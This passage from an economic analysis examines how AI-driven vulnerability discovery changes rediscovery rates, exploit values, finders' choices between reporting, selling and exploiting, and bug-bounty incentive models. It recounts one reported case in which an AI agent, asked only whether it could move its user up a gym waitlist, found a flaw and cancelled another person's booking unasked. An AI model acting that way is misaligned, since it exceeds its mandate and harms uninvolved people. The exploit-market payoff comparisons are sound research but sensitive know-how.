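C_public is the damage attackers do after the flaw becomes public, and C_private is the damage an attacker does by finding it earlier and using it in secret. If the two are equal, p has to exceed 50%.

Step 2 rested on Rescorla's analysis of 1,391 flaws, which showed no reliable sign that the supply was running out. The supply could still have been running out slowly, in which case people would eventually find every flaw and silence would only postpone the damage. Rescorla calculates that, at discount rates of 3% to 12% a year, the postponed damage is worth 66% to 89% of the same damage today. Under those assumptions, reporting is worthwhile once C_private is more than about 12% to 52% of C_public, a much easier condition to meet.

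Ozment's main objection is to step 1. Finders often use the same tools, concentrate on the same small part of a program, and rush to look for the same kind of mistake once someone has described it. The 7.7% rate for Microsoft, observed mostly over a few months, is hard to reconcile with a near-zero chance of rediscovery. Rescorla had conceded that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, but expected most of the rest to stay hidden.

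A rate well above zero does not settle whether to disclose, however. Even at Android's 21.9%, reporting would pass Rescorla's first test only if secret attacks did at least 3.6 times as much damage as public ones. The real threshold is probably lower, because the 21.9% covers only the time before a fix, while p covers the rest of the software's life.

The holder of an exploit has more to gain when a system has many flaws, because others are less likely to find the same one and the exploit lasts longer. But a rival can also more easily find a different flaw that serves the same purpose, which lowers what a buyer will pay for each year of access.

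### What a secret is worth

Suppose exclusive access to a flaw is worth v dollars a year to its holder. The holder discounts future income at a rate r and loses exclusivity at a rate h per year, however old the secret is. The chance that the secret survives to time t is e^(−ht), and a dollar received then is worth e^(−rt) today. The total value is

> V = ∫₀^∞ v e^(−rt) e^(−ht) dt = v / (r + h)

The risk of rediscovery lowers the value of a secret flaw in the same way a higher interest rate would. If the flaw is worth $1 million a year while it stays secret (v) and the interest rate (r) is 0.10, its total value is v/(r + h), where h is the yearly rate at which such secrets are lost. RAND's average life of 6.9 years (h = 0.145) gives a value of $4.1 million. If h rises to 1, the secret lasts one year on average, with a 63% chance of being lost in the first year, and the value falls to $0.9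 million.

| Average life of the secret | h | Chance of loss in the first year | Value at $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years (RAND's typical year) | 0.059 | 5.8% | $6.3 million |
| 6.9 years (RAND's average life) | 0.145 | 13.5% | $4.1 million |
| 1 year | 1 | 63% | $0.9 million |
| 3 months | 4 | 98% | $0.2 million |

Faster rediscovery has a limited effect on the value of a long-lived secret, because the holder already discounts the distant years. Doubling the rediscovery rate h from 0.145 to 0.29 cuts the value by 37%. Once h is much larger than the discount rate r, doubling h cuts the value almost in half.

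The h in the formula should include every way of losing the secret. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lose most of their exploits to code changes and fewer to rediscovery. The 0.145 leaves out flaws removed by code changes. If those changes added another 0.145 to h, the exploit in the example would be worth $2.6 million.

Chains are more fragile because the risks to each flaw add up. If a phone exploit needs six flaws and each has an h of 0.145, the chain's h is 0.87, so it lasts about 14 months on average and is worth $1.0 million. This assumes that the flaws become known independently of each other and that the holder has no spare flaws. A seller with a spare for each stage could keep the chain working much longer.

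Sellers don't necessarily want their exploits to last. One team told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its flaws to stop working after 18 months, through code changes rather than rediscovery, so that it could sell new ones. It thought customers were content with 12 months of use. A moderate rise in h could bring such a seller more repeat business if replacements are cheap to find.

### Does AI raise the rate?

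If all flaws in a program are equally easy to find, h, the yearly rate at which other people find a given flaw, is roughly the number they find in a year divided by the number that can be found. If others find 100 flaws a year and there are always 1,000 to find, h is 0.1. If AI raises their finds to 1,000 a year and new code replaces the flaws they find, h rises to 1. But if AI also makes another 9,000 flaws findable, others find 1,000 out of 10,000 a year, and h is 0.1 again.

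Similar tools would raise the rate further by leading people to the same flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gives reason to doubt Vlcek's stronger claim that the same model and prompt produce the same findings. In this test, ten inexpensive models looked for 95 published flaws that AI had originally found. On average, one pass by a model found only 68% of what the same model found in four identical passes. Two people who each run the same search once can therefore find different flaws by chance.

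Using different models made surprisingly little difference. One pass by each of the four best models found about 68 of the 95 flaws, while four passes by the strongest model found 65. If the models tended to miss very different flaws, the four together should have found many more.

An experiment on Windows comes closer to real discovery because nobody knew in advance which flaws were there. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 12 parts of the Windows kernel, without source code or hints. The models made 110 findings, covering 70 distinct, previously unknown flaws. These totals imply that between 7 and 40 of the 70 flaws (10% to 57%) were found by more than one model. For 77 of the 110 findings, another model had already inspected the function containing the flaw but never reported a valid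 new flaw there.

Results vary even when researchers tell a model where to look. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models each received the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Pesoli and colleagues warn against treating such tests as independent discovery, because choosing the right file is a large part of finding a flaw. The low scores may also be out of date, because stronger models have since appeared.

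### Collisions since AI discovery became common

Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for AI-found flaws comparable to the rates from 2017. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mobile apps, shows why rediscovery is hard for outsiders to measure. The agents found 23 flaws that were not in the public record, and maintainers confirmed 12 of them. The researchers could not see what others had reported privately, so they do not claim to have been the first to find any of the 12.

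The available evidence is testimony, and the strongest comes from Linux. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle its security reports, says they rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026). He says that most of the new reports were correct, and that two people finding the same bug went from never happening to happening daily.

More reports could produce many of these duplicates even if finders' methods were no more alike than before. Ten reports a month make 45 possible pairs and 200 make 19,900, so 20 times as many reports create over 400 times as many chances for a match.

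Researchers also seem to find the same flaws partly because they use the same tools. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to new Linux documentation, several researchers tend to find the same AI-found bugs at once, often on the same day. Random searches by more people would spread these matches over weeks.

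Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with AI as already public, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research. The survey also describes a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in the fall of 2026. Attackers tried to exploit the flaw before the agreed secrecy period ended.

There are also many more people who might find the same flaw. From January to October 2026, public vulnerability records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit. However, *SoK* finds no sign that the stock of flaws is running out in code whose age is known, so new finders still have plenty of different flaws to find.

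Old flaws give the best available hint about how much h may have changed. In software with dated releases, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. The stock of such flaws changes slowly because new code doesn't add to it. If the stock was about the same size in both years, each old flaw's chance of discovery must have risen by roughly the same factor as the reports.

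Multiplying RAND's 0.145 by 6 to 11 gives an h of 0.9 to 1.6, which would reduce the value of the $4.1 million secret to between $0.6 million and $1.0 million. This is an order-of-magnitude guess. Outside the Linux kernel, *SoK* could date only 2% to 3% of the flaws, and more thorough record-keeping may account for some of the increase. RAND's exploits also came from a specialist team, whose secrets may still be harder to find than the old flaws AI is now uncovering.

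A software maker could measure the rate directly by repeating the 2017 study on its own reports, using the date of each report and the tool that found the flaw. The comparison would be fairly reliable for makers that take as long to fix flaws as they used to, since slower fixes leave more time for duplicate reports. At TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, so slower fixes probably wouldn't explain a higher share of duplicates there.

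## How a finder chooses between selling, disclosing and exploiting

A finder with a secret flaw can report it, sell it, exploit it or keep it for later. A report or an attack can pay off within days, while a sale may pay out over months and a flaw kept for later may pay out over years. Faster rediscovery by others therefore changes which option pays best, even if prices stay the same.

### What each option pays

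In simplified form, the expected payoffs are:

> Report: qB + R
>
> Sell: P(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)
>
> Exploit: G − L
>
> Keep: v / (r + h)

For a report, B is the bounty, q is the chance that the maker accepts the report and nobody else sent it first, and R is the value of the reputation the finder gains. For a sale, P is the agreed price. The buyer pays it evenly over T years but stops if the flaw becomes known, which happens at a yearly rate h. For an attack, G is the gain and L is the expected loss from arrest and punishment. The last formula gives the value of a secret worth v a year at a discount rate r.

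Real contracts have worked much like the selling formula. Hacking Team bought the $45,000 Flash exploit in installments from a freelancer, Vitaliy Toropov. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) found from the company's leaked emails that the later payments were due only if Adobe, Flash's maker, had not patched the flaw. The broker Netragard set similar terms for exploits above $40,000.

Adobe patched one of Toropov's flaws within a month of its sale in April 2015, and Toropov supplied a replacement for free. Another flaw, sold in January 2014, stayed secret for 18 months until the leak exposed it.

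A finder who discloses a flaw can gain more from the reputation than from the bounty. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) reports that AISLE's AI system found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on January 27, 2026. AISLE sells such systems, so the announcement also advertised its product.

### A worked example

The amounts in this example are invented. A finder can report a flaw for a $60,000 bounty or sell it for $200,000, paid evenly over a year. An attack would bring in $50,000 after allowing for legal risk. Keeping the flaw is worth $30,000 a year, discounted at 10%. The report and the attack each take a week to prepare, and neither earns anything if the flaw becomes known during that week.

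| Option | Secret lasts 17 years on average (h = 0.06) | Secret lasts 3 months on average (h = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Report | $59,900 | $55,600 |
| Sell | $194,000 | $49,000 |
| Exploit | $49,900 | $46,300 |
| Keep | $187,500 | $7,300 |

When a flaw stays secret for years, selling it pays more than three times as much as reporting it. When it stays secret for only three months, reporting pays the most, and the value of keeping the flaw falls by 96%. The value of attacking immediately falls by only 7%, so a criminal has as much reason to act quickly as an honest finder does.

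The result depends heavily on the contract. The sale would still bring in about $161,000 at h = 4 on Toropov's terms, which are half up front and the rest within two months. But the buyer would then bear most of the risk, and one who expects three months of use will not offer the same $200,000.

Sellers can also insure buyers against patches. Toropov wanted full payment up front and offered a free replacement if the flaw was patched within two months. Hacking Team believed that its competitor Gamma already had a similar arrangement with the exploit seller VUPEN, which constantly restocked Gamma's set of zero-days. AI makes replacements cheaper to provide, at least for exploits that a model can help produce.

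Slow negotiations also become riskier for the seller. Hacking Team began discussing a Firefox exploit with one broker in December 2014 and was still negotiating when the broker sold it to someone else. At h = 4, the chance that the seller still has a secret to sell after three months of talks is only 37%.

The table overstates the payoff from reporting because it assumes that nobody has reported the flaw yet. Suppose others report a flaw after three months on average, and the maker takes another three months to release a fix. A finder who finds the flaw at a random point in those six months has a 50% chance of being too late for the bounty, which lowers the expected payoff from reporting to about $28,000. A seller whose installments continue until the fix would expect about $61,000 if the buyer still agreed to the old price. When flaws stay secret for less time, reporting therefore becomes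 more attractive relative to selling only if the finder is usually first or buyers cut their offers.

A $60,000 bounty is also generous. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes an AI system that searches commercial software for flaws without its source code. According to the paper, the system's developers reported 39 zero-days to Microsoft and received $203,000, or about $5,200 per flaw. At that bounty, the $200,000 sale would pay more if secrets lasted longer than about ten days. But few of the 39 flaws would have sold for $200,000, because buyers at that price want a reliable exploit.

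### Do attackers act sooner and keep less?

If flaws are staying secret for less time, attackers should use them sooner after finding them. They can also prepare attacks faster. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, researchers had produced sophisticated exploits in hours even with models older than Mythos.

The figures on actual attacks fit the prediction but do not test it well. The security firm VulnCheck found that nearly 29% of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% a year earlier, according to an event notice on GovEvents. The notice also says that Mythos did not start this trend. In addition, the figure compares the first known attack with publication, while the prediction is about the time between discovery and attack. If a spy agency held a flaw for three years and first used it the day before publication, that flaw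 would still count toward the 29%.

The second prediction is that finders will stockpile less. Clay, a vice president at TrendAI, expects the opposite: a hostile state running AI discovery continuously could build a stockpile orders of magnitude larger than any before. Both predictions can be right about something, because the size of a stockpile depends on two rates:

> flaws in the stockpile = flaws found per year ÷ h

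A group that finds 10 flaws a year and loses them at a rate of 0.145 per year ends up holding about 69. If AI multiplies both rates by ten, the group still holds about 69, but each flaw lasts about eight months on average instead of seven years. The stockpile shrinks only if the loss rate rises by a larger factor than the discovery rate. If a state has powerful models before its rivals do, its stockpile could easily grow for a while.

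Outsiders cannot check which is happening because, as Ellis points out, nobody observes how fast governments' stockpiles run down, so analysts have to infer it.

Software makers may be building the largest stockpiles of unfixed flaws. A company that scans its own code will find more flaws than it can fix before a release, so it ships the product with known flaws. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that a list of these flaws is worth more to an attacker who steals it than the source code, because someone has already located, confirmed and ranked them.

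Few laws push makers to disclose such flaws. Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to give an early warning within 24 hours, but only for flaws that somebody is actively exploiting. Its rules on fixing flaws apply from December 2027.

### Targets that were never worth an expert's time

Most software has never had strong defenses, yet nobody attacked most of it with new exploits. The computer scientist Adam Chlipala attributes this to a shortage of experts, an explanation that Sistany summarizes and accepts. Few people could find and exploit new flaws, and they worked where the zero-day market paid best. Other software was safe because it was not worth their time to attack. AI removes that protection by ending the shortage.

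Small targets were protected even when attacking them was profitable, because experts could earn more per hour elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, an expert can spend 1,000 hours on a phone exploit that sells for $500,000, or 200 hours breaking into the billing system of a small chain of clinics for $20,000. The phone exploit pays $500 an hour and the billing system pays $100, so the expert never attacks the clinics. If AI cuts the work on the billing system to ten hours, that job pays $2,000 an hour.

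AI agents can now find flaws in systems too minor for any expert to spend an afternoon on, such as a gym's booking system. Schneier on Security (2026) recounts how a man on the waiting list for a class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. He had not asked for a hack, but the agent discovered that the system let anyone cancel other people's reservations, tested this on the person at the top of the list, and reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third.

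This story also fits the prediction that less skilled people will enter the field. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* stresses exploitation more than discovery, because a model that writes the exploit gives attackers abilities they do not understand. AI companies can watch for such use of their own models, but not of models that people run themselves. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used one of these, Kimi K3, to find new flaws in real software. The sharp rise in first-time names in public vulnerability records also fits the prediction, although those records credit only people who report flaws, so they leave out newcomers who attack.

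Chlipala's argument has a gap, because attackers did not need experts to reach small organizations. They could use known flaws, stolen passwords or deceptive emails. The shortage of experts protected obscure software much more than obscure organizations. Pesoli and colleagues note that Google counted only 90 zero-days used by attackers in 2025. A clinic with weak passwords was already unsafe, and a cheaper zero-day adds little to its danger.

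Defenders also gain from cheap discovery, as Chlipala acknowledges. They can scan code before they release it, or use mathematical proofs to rule out whole types of flaw. Sistany objects that neither remedy does much for software already in use, which contains most of the unprotected code. Attackers can start on old systems today, but replacing them takes a decade or more.

### Smart contracts, where a flaw is money

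A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, often with public code, that holds and transfers cryptocurrency. A thief who exploits a flaw in one gets the money immediately, without having to find a buyer for the flaw. Smart contracts are therefore where cheap discovery should be most likely to lead to more attacks on smaller targets.

In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic, ran AI agents in simulation on 2,849 recently launched smart contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two zero-days and wrote exploits that would have earned $3,694. With GPT-5, the search cost $3,476 in model fees, which would have left a profit of only $218. But almost all the fees went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and an attacker could skip many of those with better filters.

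Other people acted on both flaws before the team could. A real attacker used one to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it. While the team was arranging to rescue the money exposed by the other, an anonymous "white-hat", a hacker who acts to protect users, recovered it and returned it to its owners. Two flaws are far too few to estimate a rate, but flaws in this market seem to stay secret for days or weeks.

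Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, compare what such a search pays an attacker and a bounty hunter. Both use the same tool, and each has an equal chance of finding a flaw first. The expected payoffs per scan are:

> attacker: ρV/2 − c
>
> bounty hunter: ρbV/2 − c

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V is the amount a thief could take, b is the bounty as a share of V, and c is the cost of a scan. With ρ at 0.1%, b at 10% and c at $3, the attacker breaks even when V is $6,000 and the bounty hunter when V is $60,000. The gap also compounds, because a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

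The assumed share of flawed contracts looks reasonable, since Xiao and colleagues found two in 2,849 contracts, a rate of 0.07%. But the tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty, and the model leaves out the attacker's legal risk. If a successful theft carries an expected penalty of L, the attacker's break-even point rises to $6,000 + L. An expected penalty of $54,000 would close the gap. Thieves who can stay anonymous may face a much smaller one, so the quality of policing matters about as much as the size of the bounty.

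The comparison also leaves out the contract's owner, who stands to lose all of V and can scan the contract before launch. If a thief would otherwise be certain to find any flaw, a $3 scan is worthwhile for an owner with as little as $3,000 at stake. Users of contracts whose owners neither scan nor offer a bounty are in the worst position. Both flawed contracts in Anthropic's study were of this kind. One developer never replied, and the team found no way to contact the other.

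Speed matters to defenders. Gervais and Zhou report that the best model, o3-pro, had a 46.5% chance of finding an exploit before the real attack took place if the analysis started without delay, and a 21.0% chance if it started a week late. Their summary suggests a larger drop, from 86–89% to 6–21%, because the first range is the chance that a run finishes before the real attack, whether or not it finds anything, while the second also requires the run to find an exploit.

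Attacks became more frequent in 2026. The blockchain security firm PeckShield, cited by zkSecurity, counted 16 hacks in January, around 40 a month from April to June, and a record 50 in August. August's losses were $136 million, about half of July's. zkSecurity concludes that attackers are striking more often and taking less each time.

One month's drop is weak evidence for that, since a single large theft can make up most of a month's losses. August's hacks still averaged $2.7 million, so the victims in these counts were not all small. The counts probably leave out thefts of $1,000, like the one Xiao and colleagues observed. The firm also has no record of which attackers used AI.

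zkSecurity audits zero-knowledge systems, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. It writes that this code had an "accidental shelter" because few attackers understood it and simpler contracts often held more money. The first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, both in 2026, used a basic setup mistake that audits usually ignore but that a model detects immediately when given a very simple prompt. This fits Chlipala's argument fairly closely, because the flaw was easy to find but hardly anyone had thought it worth looking.

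### Should a government keep a flaw?

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can spy with it or have it fixed. Suppose spying brings in v a year. A rival secretly finds the same flaw at a yearly rate k, and from then on does damage D a year to the government's own citizens and companies. The flaw becomes public at a rate h, and a fix then ends both the spying and the damage. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile if

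> v / (r + h) > Dk / [(r + h)(r + h + k)]

which simplifies to

> v > D × k / (r + h + k)

The table uses a discount rate of 10% and RAND's average life for h. The starting value of k is invented, because nobody has measured how often two secret stockpiles overlap.

| Who finds flaws faster | h | k | Keep the flaw if v is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.145 | 0.05 | 17% of D |
| Everyone, by ten times | 1.45 | 0.5 | 24% of D |
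| Only the rival | 0.145 | 0.5 | 67% of D |
| Only people who report flaws | 1.45 | 0.05 | 3% of D |

Faster rediscovery makes the case for government disclosure much stronger if rivals speed up more than honest finders do. If everyone speeds up equally, a rival is more likely to find the flaw but has less time to use it before somebody reports it, so the government should not necessarily disclose more.

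If honest finders speed up the most, keeping a flaw secret does little harm, but the secret also loses most of its value. Building and maintaining an exploit could then cost more than the flaw is worth.

The formula leaves out the risk of theft. Use of an exploit can rise as much as 100,000-fold after it becomes public, according to research cited in eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research*. A single leak does more damage when the stockpile is larger. If a leak would do $50 million of damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year, keeping the flaw secret has to be worth another $500,000 a year to the government.

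Governments also have less control over h than they used to. CEPA notes that when a private company controls a model like Mythos, it is unclear who should decide whether to disclose a flaw, to whom and when. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to twelve partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than forty other organizations that maintain critical software. These organizations have no way of knowing whether a flaw they fix is one that a government was keeping.

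### Do most finders care about the price?

In these comparisons, a finder is assumed to take the option with the highest expected payoff. Many people in security would object that most finders never consider selling to a broker or attacking anyone, because it would be illegal or wrong, or would end their career. In studies of bug bounties, finders also respond little to the size of the reward.

Good evidence supports the objection. The team that earned about $5,200 per flaw from Microsoft chose to report all 39. Even in smart contracts, where theft pays most directly, some people who could steal do not. White-hats exploited one of the first two flawed zero-knowledge systems to rescue roughly $1.5 million, while whoever exploited the other took 5 ether, worth far less. But attackers later drained another system, Aztec Connect, twice within a few days, taking about $2.2 million each time.

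Finders also often don't know what their work is worth. Hacking Team hired the researcher Eugene Ching for about $60,000 a year and paid him a $20,000 bonus for one exploit. Digital News Asia's *Hacking Team leaks* quotes a Wired report that the exploit could have sold for $80,000 on its own. Ching apparently also tested exploits for the Singaporean army. Selling to governments can be legal and respectable, so legal and moral concerns don't rule out every sale.

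Finders can also switch from disclosing flaws to selling them. Starting in 2011, Toropov reported dozens of flaws to programs that pass them on for repair. His reports dropped off steeply toward the end of 2013, about when his sales to Hacking Team began, and Tsyrklevich suspects the two are connected.

The objection is therefore probably right about most finders, but it is weaker as a forecast of attacks. If 99% of 10,000 finders would never sell or attack, the other 100 can still do a lot of damage when each can search thousands of programs. AI also gives these abilities to people who have no security career to lose. The honest majority limits the damage mainly by reporting flaws before the others can use them. How well this works depends on how many of the same flaws both groups find and how quickly makers release fixes.

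## Bug bounties as a race between researchers and attackers

A bug bounty protects users when a researcher reports a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have used. Economists model this as a race in which researchers and attackers look for the same flaws and only the first to find one gains anything. The model used here comes from *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024).

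The software's maker first chooses when to release its product and what bounties to offer. Researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search. The model assumes that attackers have no use for minor flaws. In the paper's main case, expert researchers also look only for severe flaws and leave the minor ones to beginners. The race is therefore between experts and attackers, and "researchers" below means the experts.

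### What each side stands to gain

The expected payoffs are:

> researcher: F × P_r × (B + R) − ½ × c_r × e_r²
>
> attacker: F × P_a × G − ½ × c_a × e_a²

F is the chance that the released software still contains a severe flaw. P_r and P_a are the chances that this particular researcher or attacker finds it first. A researcher who finds it first receives the bounty B and gains reputation worth R, while an attacker who does so gains G. The last term is the cost of searching, where e is effort and c sets how expensive it is. Because effort is squared, doubling it quadruples the cost.

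With n researchers and m attackers, each searcher's chance of being first is:

> P = 1/(n + m) × (own effort ÷ average effort of everyone else)

If everybody searches equally hard, everybody has the same chance. Someone who searches twice as hard as the average rival has twice that chance.

Gal-Or and colleagues prove two main propositions:

1. A higher bounty for severe flaws makes researchers search harder. Researchers become more likely to find a flaw first, and attackers less likely.
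2. If the maker's most profitable bounty is above zero, the maker earns more with a bounty program than without one.

The second proposition is weaker than it sounds, because a maker that could have offered nothing and chose to pay must already expect to gain from paying. The model also assumes that the program stops researchers from publishing flaws without warning, and that reading reports costs the maker nothing. The second assumption means the result offers little reassurance to a maker with thousands of reports to check.

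Less reassuringly, the paper finds that makers with a bounty program release their software earlier and with more flaws, because they count on researchers to find some of them afterwards. It also finds that a maker that can choose how many experts to invite should invite only about half as many as there are attackers.

### When search gets cheaper for everyone

Gal-Or and colleagues do not ask what happens when AI makes search cheaper for both sides at once, but their equations imply an answer. A researcher keeps searching until a little more effort costs as much as it is expected to bring in, which gives:

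> c_r × e_r × (average effort of everyone else) = F × (B + R) ÷ (n + m)

The attackers' condition is the same, with c_a, e_a and G in place of c_r, e_r and B + R. Suppose the cost of search falls by a factor of k for everyone, while n and m stay fixed. The right-hand side does not change, but c on the left falls to c/k, so the product of the two efforts has to rise k-fold. That happens if everyone's effort rises by a factor of √k.

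Each searcher's chance of winning stays the same, because it depends only on effort relative to the others. Spending on search also stays the same:

> ½ × (c/k) × (√k × e)² = ½ × c × e²

So each searcher's expected payoff doesn't change either. If search becomes 100 times cheaper, everyone searches ten times as much, spends the same amount and wins as often as before. If reports increase in proportion to effort, the maker receives ten times as many reports but no more protection. It still pays only one bounty per flaw, so the average payment per report falls by 90%.

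The √k comes from squaring effort in the cost formula, which probably overstates how quickly AI search becomes expensive. A thousand runs of a model cost about a thousand times as much as one run, but squaring makes them cost a million times as much. If cost rose with effort to the power of 1.25, a 100-fold fall in the cost of search would produce about 40 times as many reports, but the maker would still be no safer.

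The formula for the chance of winning matters more. Gal-Or and colleagues base their main model on the difference between a searcher's effort and the others' average, and put the ratio used above in an appendix. In the main model, cheaper search raises effort k-fold and helps whichever side has more to gain relative to its costs. If attackers have more to gain, the maker becomes less safe. But this model can't describe a 100-fold change, because effort must stay between 0 and 1 and one side's chance of winning would soon fall to zero.

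Cheaper search also uncovers flaws that nobody would otherwise have found for years, which gives researchers more to report and attackers more to use. Both versions omit this effect because they take F as given and model only who finds the flaw first.

### When one side gains more than the other

Equal gains are a special case. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) extends the ratio version of the model and gives it example values: ten attackers, 25.8 researchers (the model allows fractions), a 50% chance that a severe flaw remains, a bounty of 20.46, a reputational gain of 10 and an attacker's gain of 96. The bounty and gains are in the model's units, not dollars. Solving the model's equations for other cases gives the following results, with the two sides' shares rescaled to total 100%.

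| Case | Attackers find the flaw first | Researchers' total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 57% | 1 |
| Search ten times cheaper for everyone | 57% | 3.2 |
| 20 attackers instead of 10 | 72% | 0.8 |
| Search ten times cheaper for researchers only | 10% | 4.5 |
| Search ten times cheaper for attackers only | 94% | 0.4 |

Getting better tools first matters far more than how good the tools are. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The advantage may last only a few months, until freely downloadable models catch up, but a flaw that researchers report in those months stays fixed on every machine that installs the update.

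Cheaper search alone gives neither researchers nor attackers a new reason to join, because each searcher's payoff stays the same. But AI also lowers the skill needed to take part, which makes entry easier for both groups, and no maker or platform can turn attackers away.

### Do entry barriers help the maker?

Many bounty programs now make reports harder to submit, for example by requiring a working demonstration or a deposit. Oyama and colleagues ask whether such barriers benefit the maker, and add two costs to the race.

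The first is a cost of taking part, which only researchers pay. Researchers join until the expected payoff just covers this cost. The second is the maker's cost of checking reports, which the model sets at β per unit of researchers' effort. β depends on how many reports a unit of effort produces and how much each one costs to check.

Oyama and colleagues raise the cost of taking part from 0.1285 to 0.175, values they chose so that the number of researchers falls from 25.8 to 8.8. The bounty stays at 20.46, and each successful attack costs the maker 30. The maker's costs then change as follows (the split between damage and bounties comes from solving their equations):

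| Maker's costs | Low barrier | High barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage from attackers | 8.65 | 12.21 |
| Bounties paid | 4.45 | 2.07 |
| Total if checking is free (β = 0) | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| Checking if β = 0.4 | 3.70 | 1.47 |
| Total if β = 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 |

When checking is free, the barrier leaves the maker 1.177 worse off, because attackers face fewer rivals. The barrier also cuts researchers' total effort by 5.57 units, which saves the maker 5.57 × β, where β is the cost of checking per unit of effort. The barrier therefore benefits the maker only when β is above 1.177 ÷ 5.57, or about 0.211. Such a threshold exists in all 14 sets of values that Oyama and colleagues tried, although in five of them the barrier drives every researcher away.

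A platform could easily miss that the maker has become less safe, because each remaining researcher's chance of winning rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, and average earnings rise with it.

The derivation in the previous part also shows how this threshold moves. If search becomes k times cheaper for everyone, researchers' payoffs don't change, so the same number take part at each level of the barrier. The damage and the bounties stay the same too. But each researcher now searches √k times as much, so the barrier prevents √k times as much checking:

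> threshold = 1.177 ÷ (5.57 × √k) = 0.211 ÷ √k

A 100-fold fall in the cost of search lowers the threshold to 0.021. A maker with β at 0.1 would have lost from the barrier before the fall but would gain from it afterwards. To keep the same position relative to the threshold, the maker would have to cut its checking costs tenfold, and checking costs have fallen more slowly than search costs. The calculation assumes that AI does not change the cost of taking part. If AI also writes the required demonstrations, the barrier keeps out fewer people.

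### Makers that can change their bounties

A maker that adjusts its bounty whenever the rules change gains nothing from the barrier at the example values, because it can reduce the number of reports by paying less. With β at 0.2, the maker's best response to the barrier is to raise its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. This keeps 42% of the researchers, but the maker's total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

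Once β passes 0.302, the best bounty is too low to attract anyone, and the program effectively closes. This threshold also falls by a factor of √k when search costs fall by a factor of k, so a 100-fold drop in costs lowers it to 0.030. In the model, some makers therefore stop paying for reports even though attackers are as dangerous as before. Oyama and colleagues don't consider the sudden shutdown realistic, because real programs decline gradually.

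More attackers can also drive all researchers out of a bounty program. If there were 20 attackers instead of ten and the bounty stayed the same, a lone researcher would expect to earn about 0.111, less than even the lower cost of taking part, so every researcher would leave.

All the researchers also leave if the maker searches its own code and halves the chance that a severe flaw remains, because that halves their payoffs. The maker is still better off. Attackers now win every race, but a severe flaw is half as likely to remain, so expected damage is 7.5, compared with 13.10 for damage and bounties combined before. The maker should search its own code as long as the search costs less than 5.6, even if that ends the bounty program.

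### What the entry-barrier model leaves out

The most important omission from the model is junk reports. In the model, every report comes from a capable researcher's real search and costs the same to check. Platforms introduced their barriers mainly to stop worthless AI-generated reports, so the model leaves out the main benefit of the rules it evaluates. At β = 0.1, for example, the barrier costs the maker about 0.62, but it would leave the maker better off if it stopped all junk reports and those were costing more than that.

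Oyama and colleagues accept this limit, and add that a filter that removed only worthless reports would be better than any barrier. Such filters are hard to build. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers closed some of the reports without payment because GitGuardian had not shown that the keys could be exploited, which it could not have done without carrying out an attack.

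Nobody has measured β either. The example values make attackers win most races, but real attackers exploit only a few percent of published flaws. When Oyama and colleagues lower the attackers' gain so that attackers win 5% to 50% of races, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. The threshold rises to 0.656 if the maker sets its bounty after researchers have joined instead of before.

The model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. RAND's low rediscovery rates suggest that they often don't, and reporting a flaw no attacker would have found prevents no damage. The result is sensitive to this assumption. The barrier adds 3.56 to the expected damage and saves 2.39 in bounties, so if the true increase in damage were a third smaller, the barrier would break even with no checking costs. The assumption should become more accurate as AI leads more people to the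 same flaws.

A maker can still test a barrier without knowing β. Attackers cannot pick up more flaws than researchers stop reporting, so the barrier has certainly helped if:

> savings on checking and bounties > damage per attack × valid severe reports lost

If a maker loses two such reports and an attack would cost it $100,000, savings above $200,000 would outweigh the losses even if attackers exploited both flaws. With smaller savings, the outcome depends on whether attackers find those flaws. A rise in attacks takes much longer to notice than a drop in reports. Oyama and colleagues calculate that a maker would notice the drop after about 13 reports, but would need about 112 breaches to notice the rise.

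### Do researchers respond to bigger bounties?

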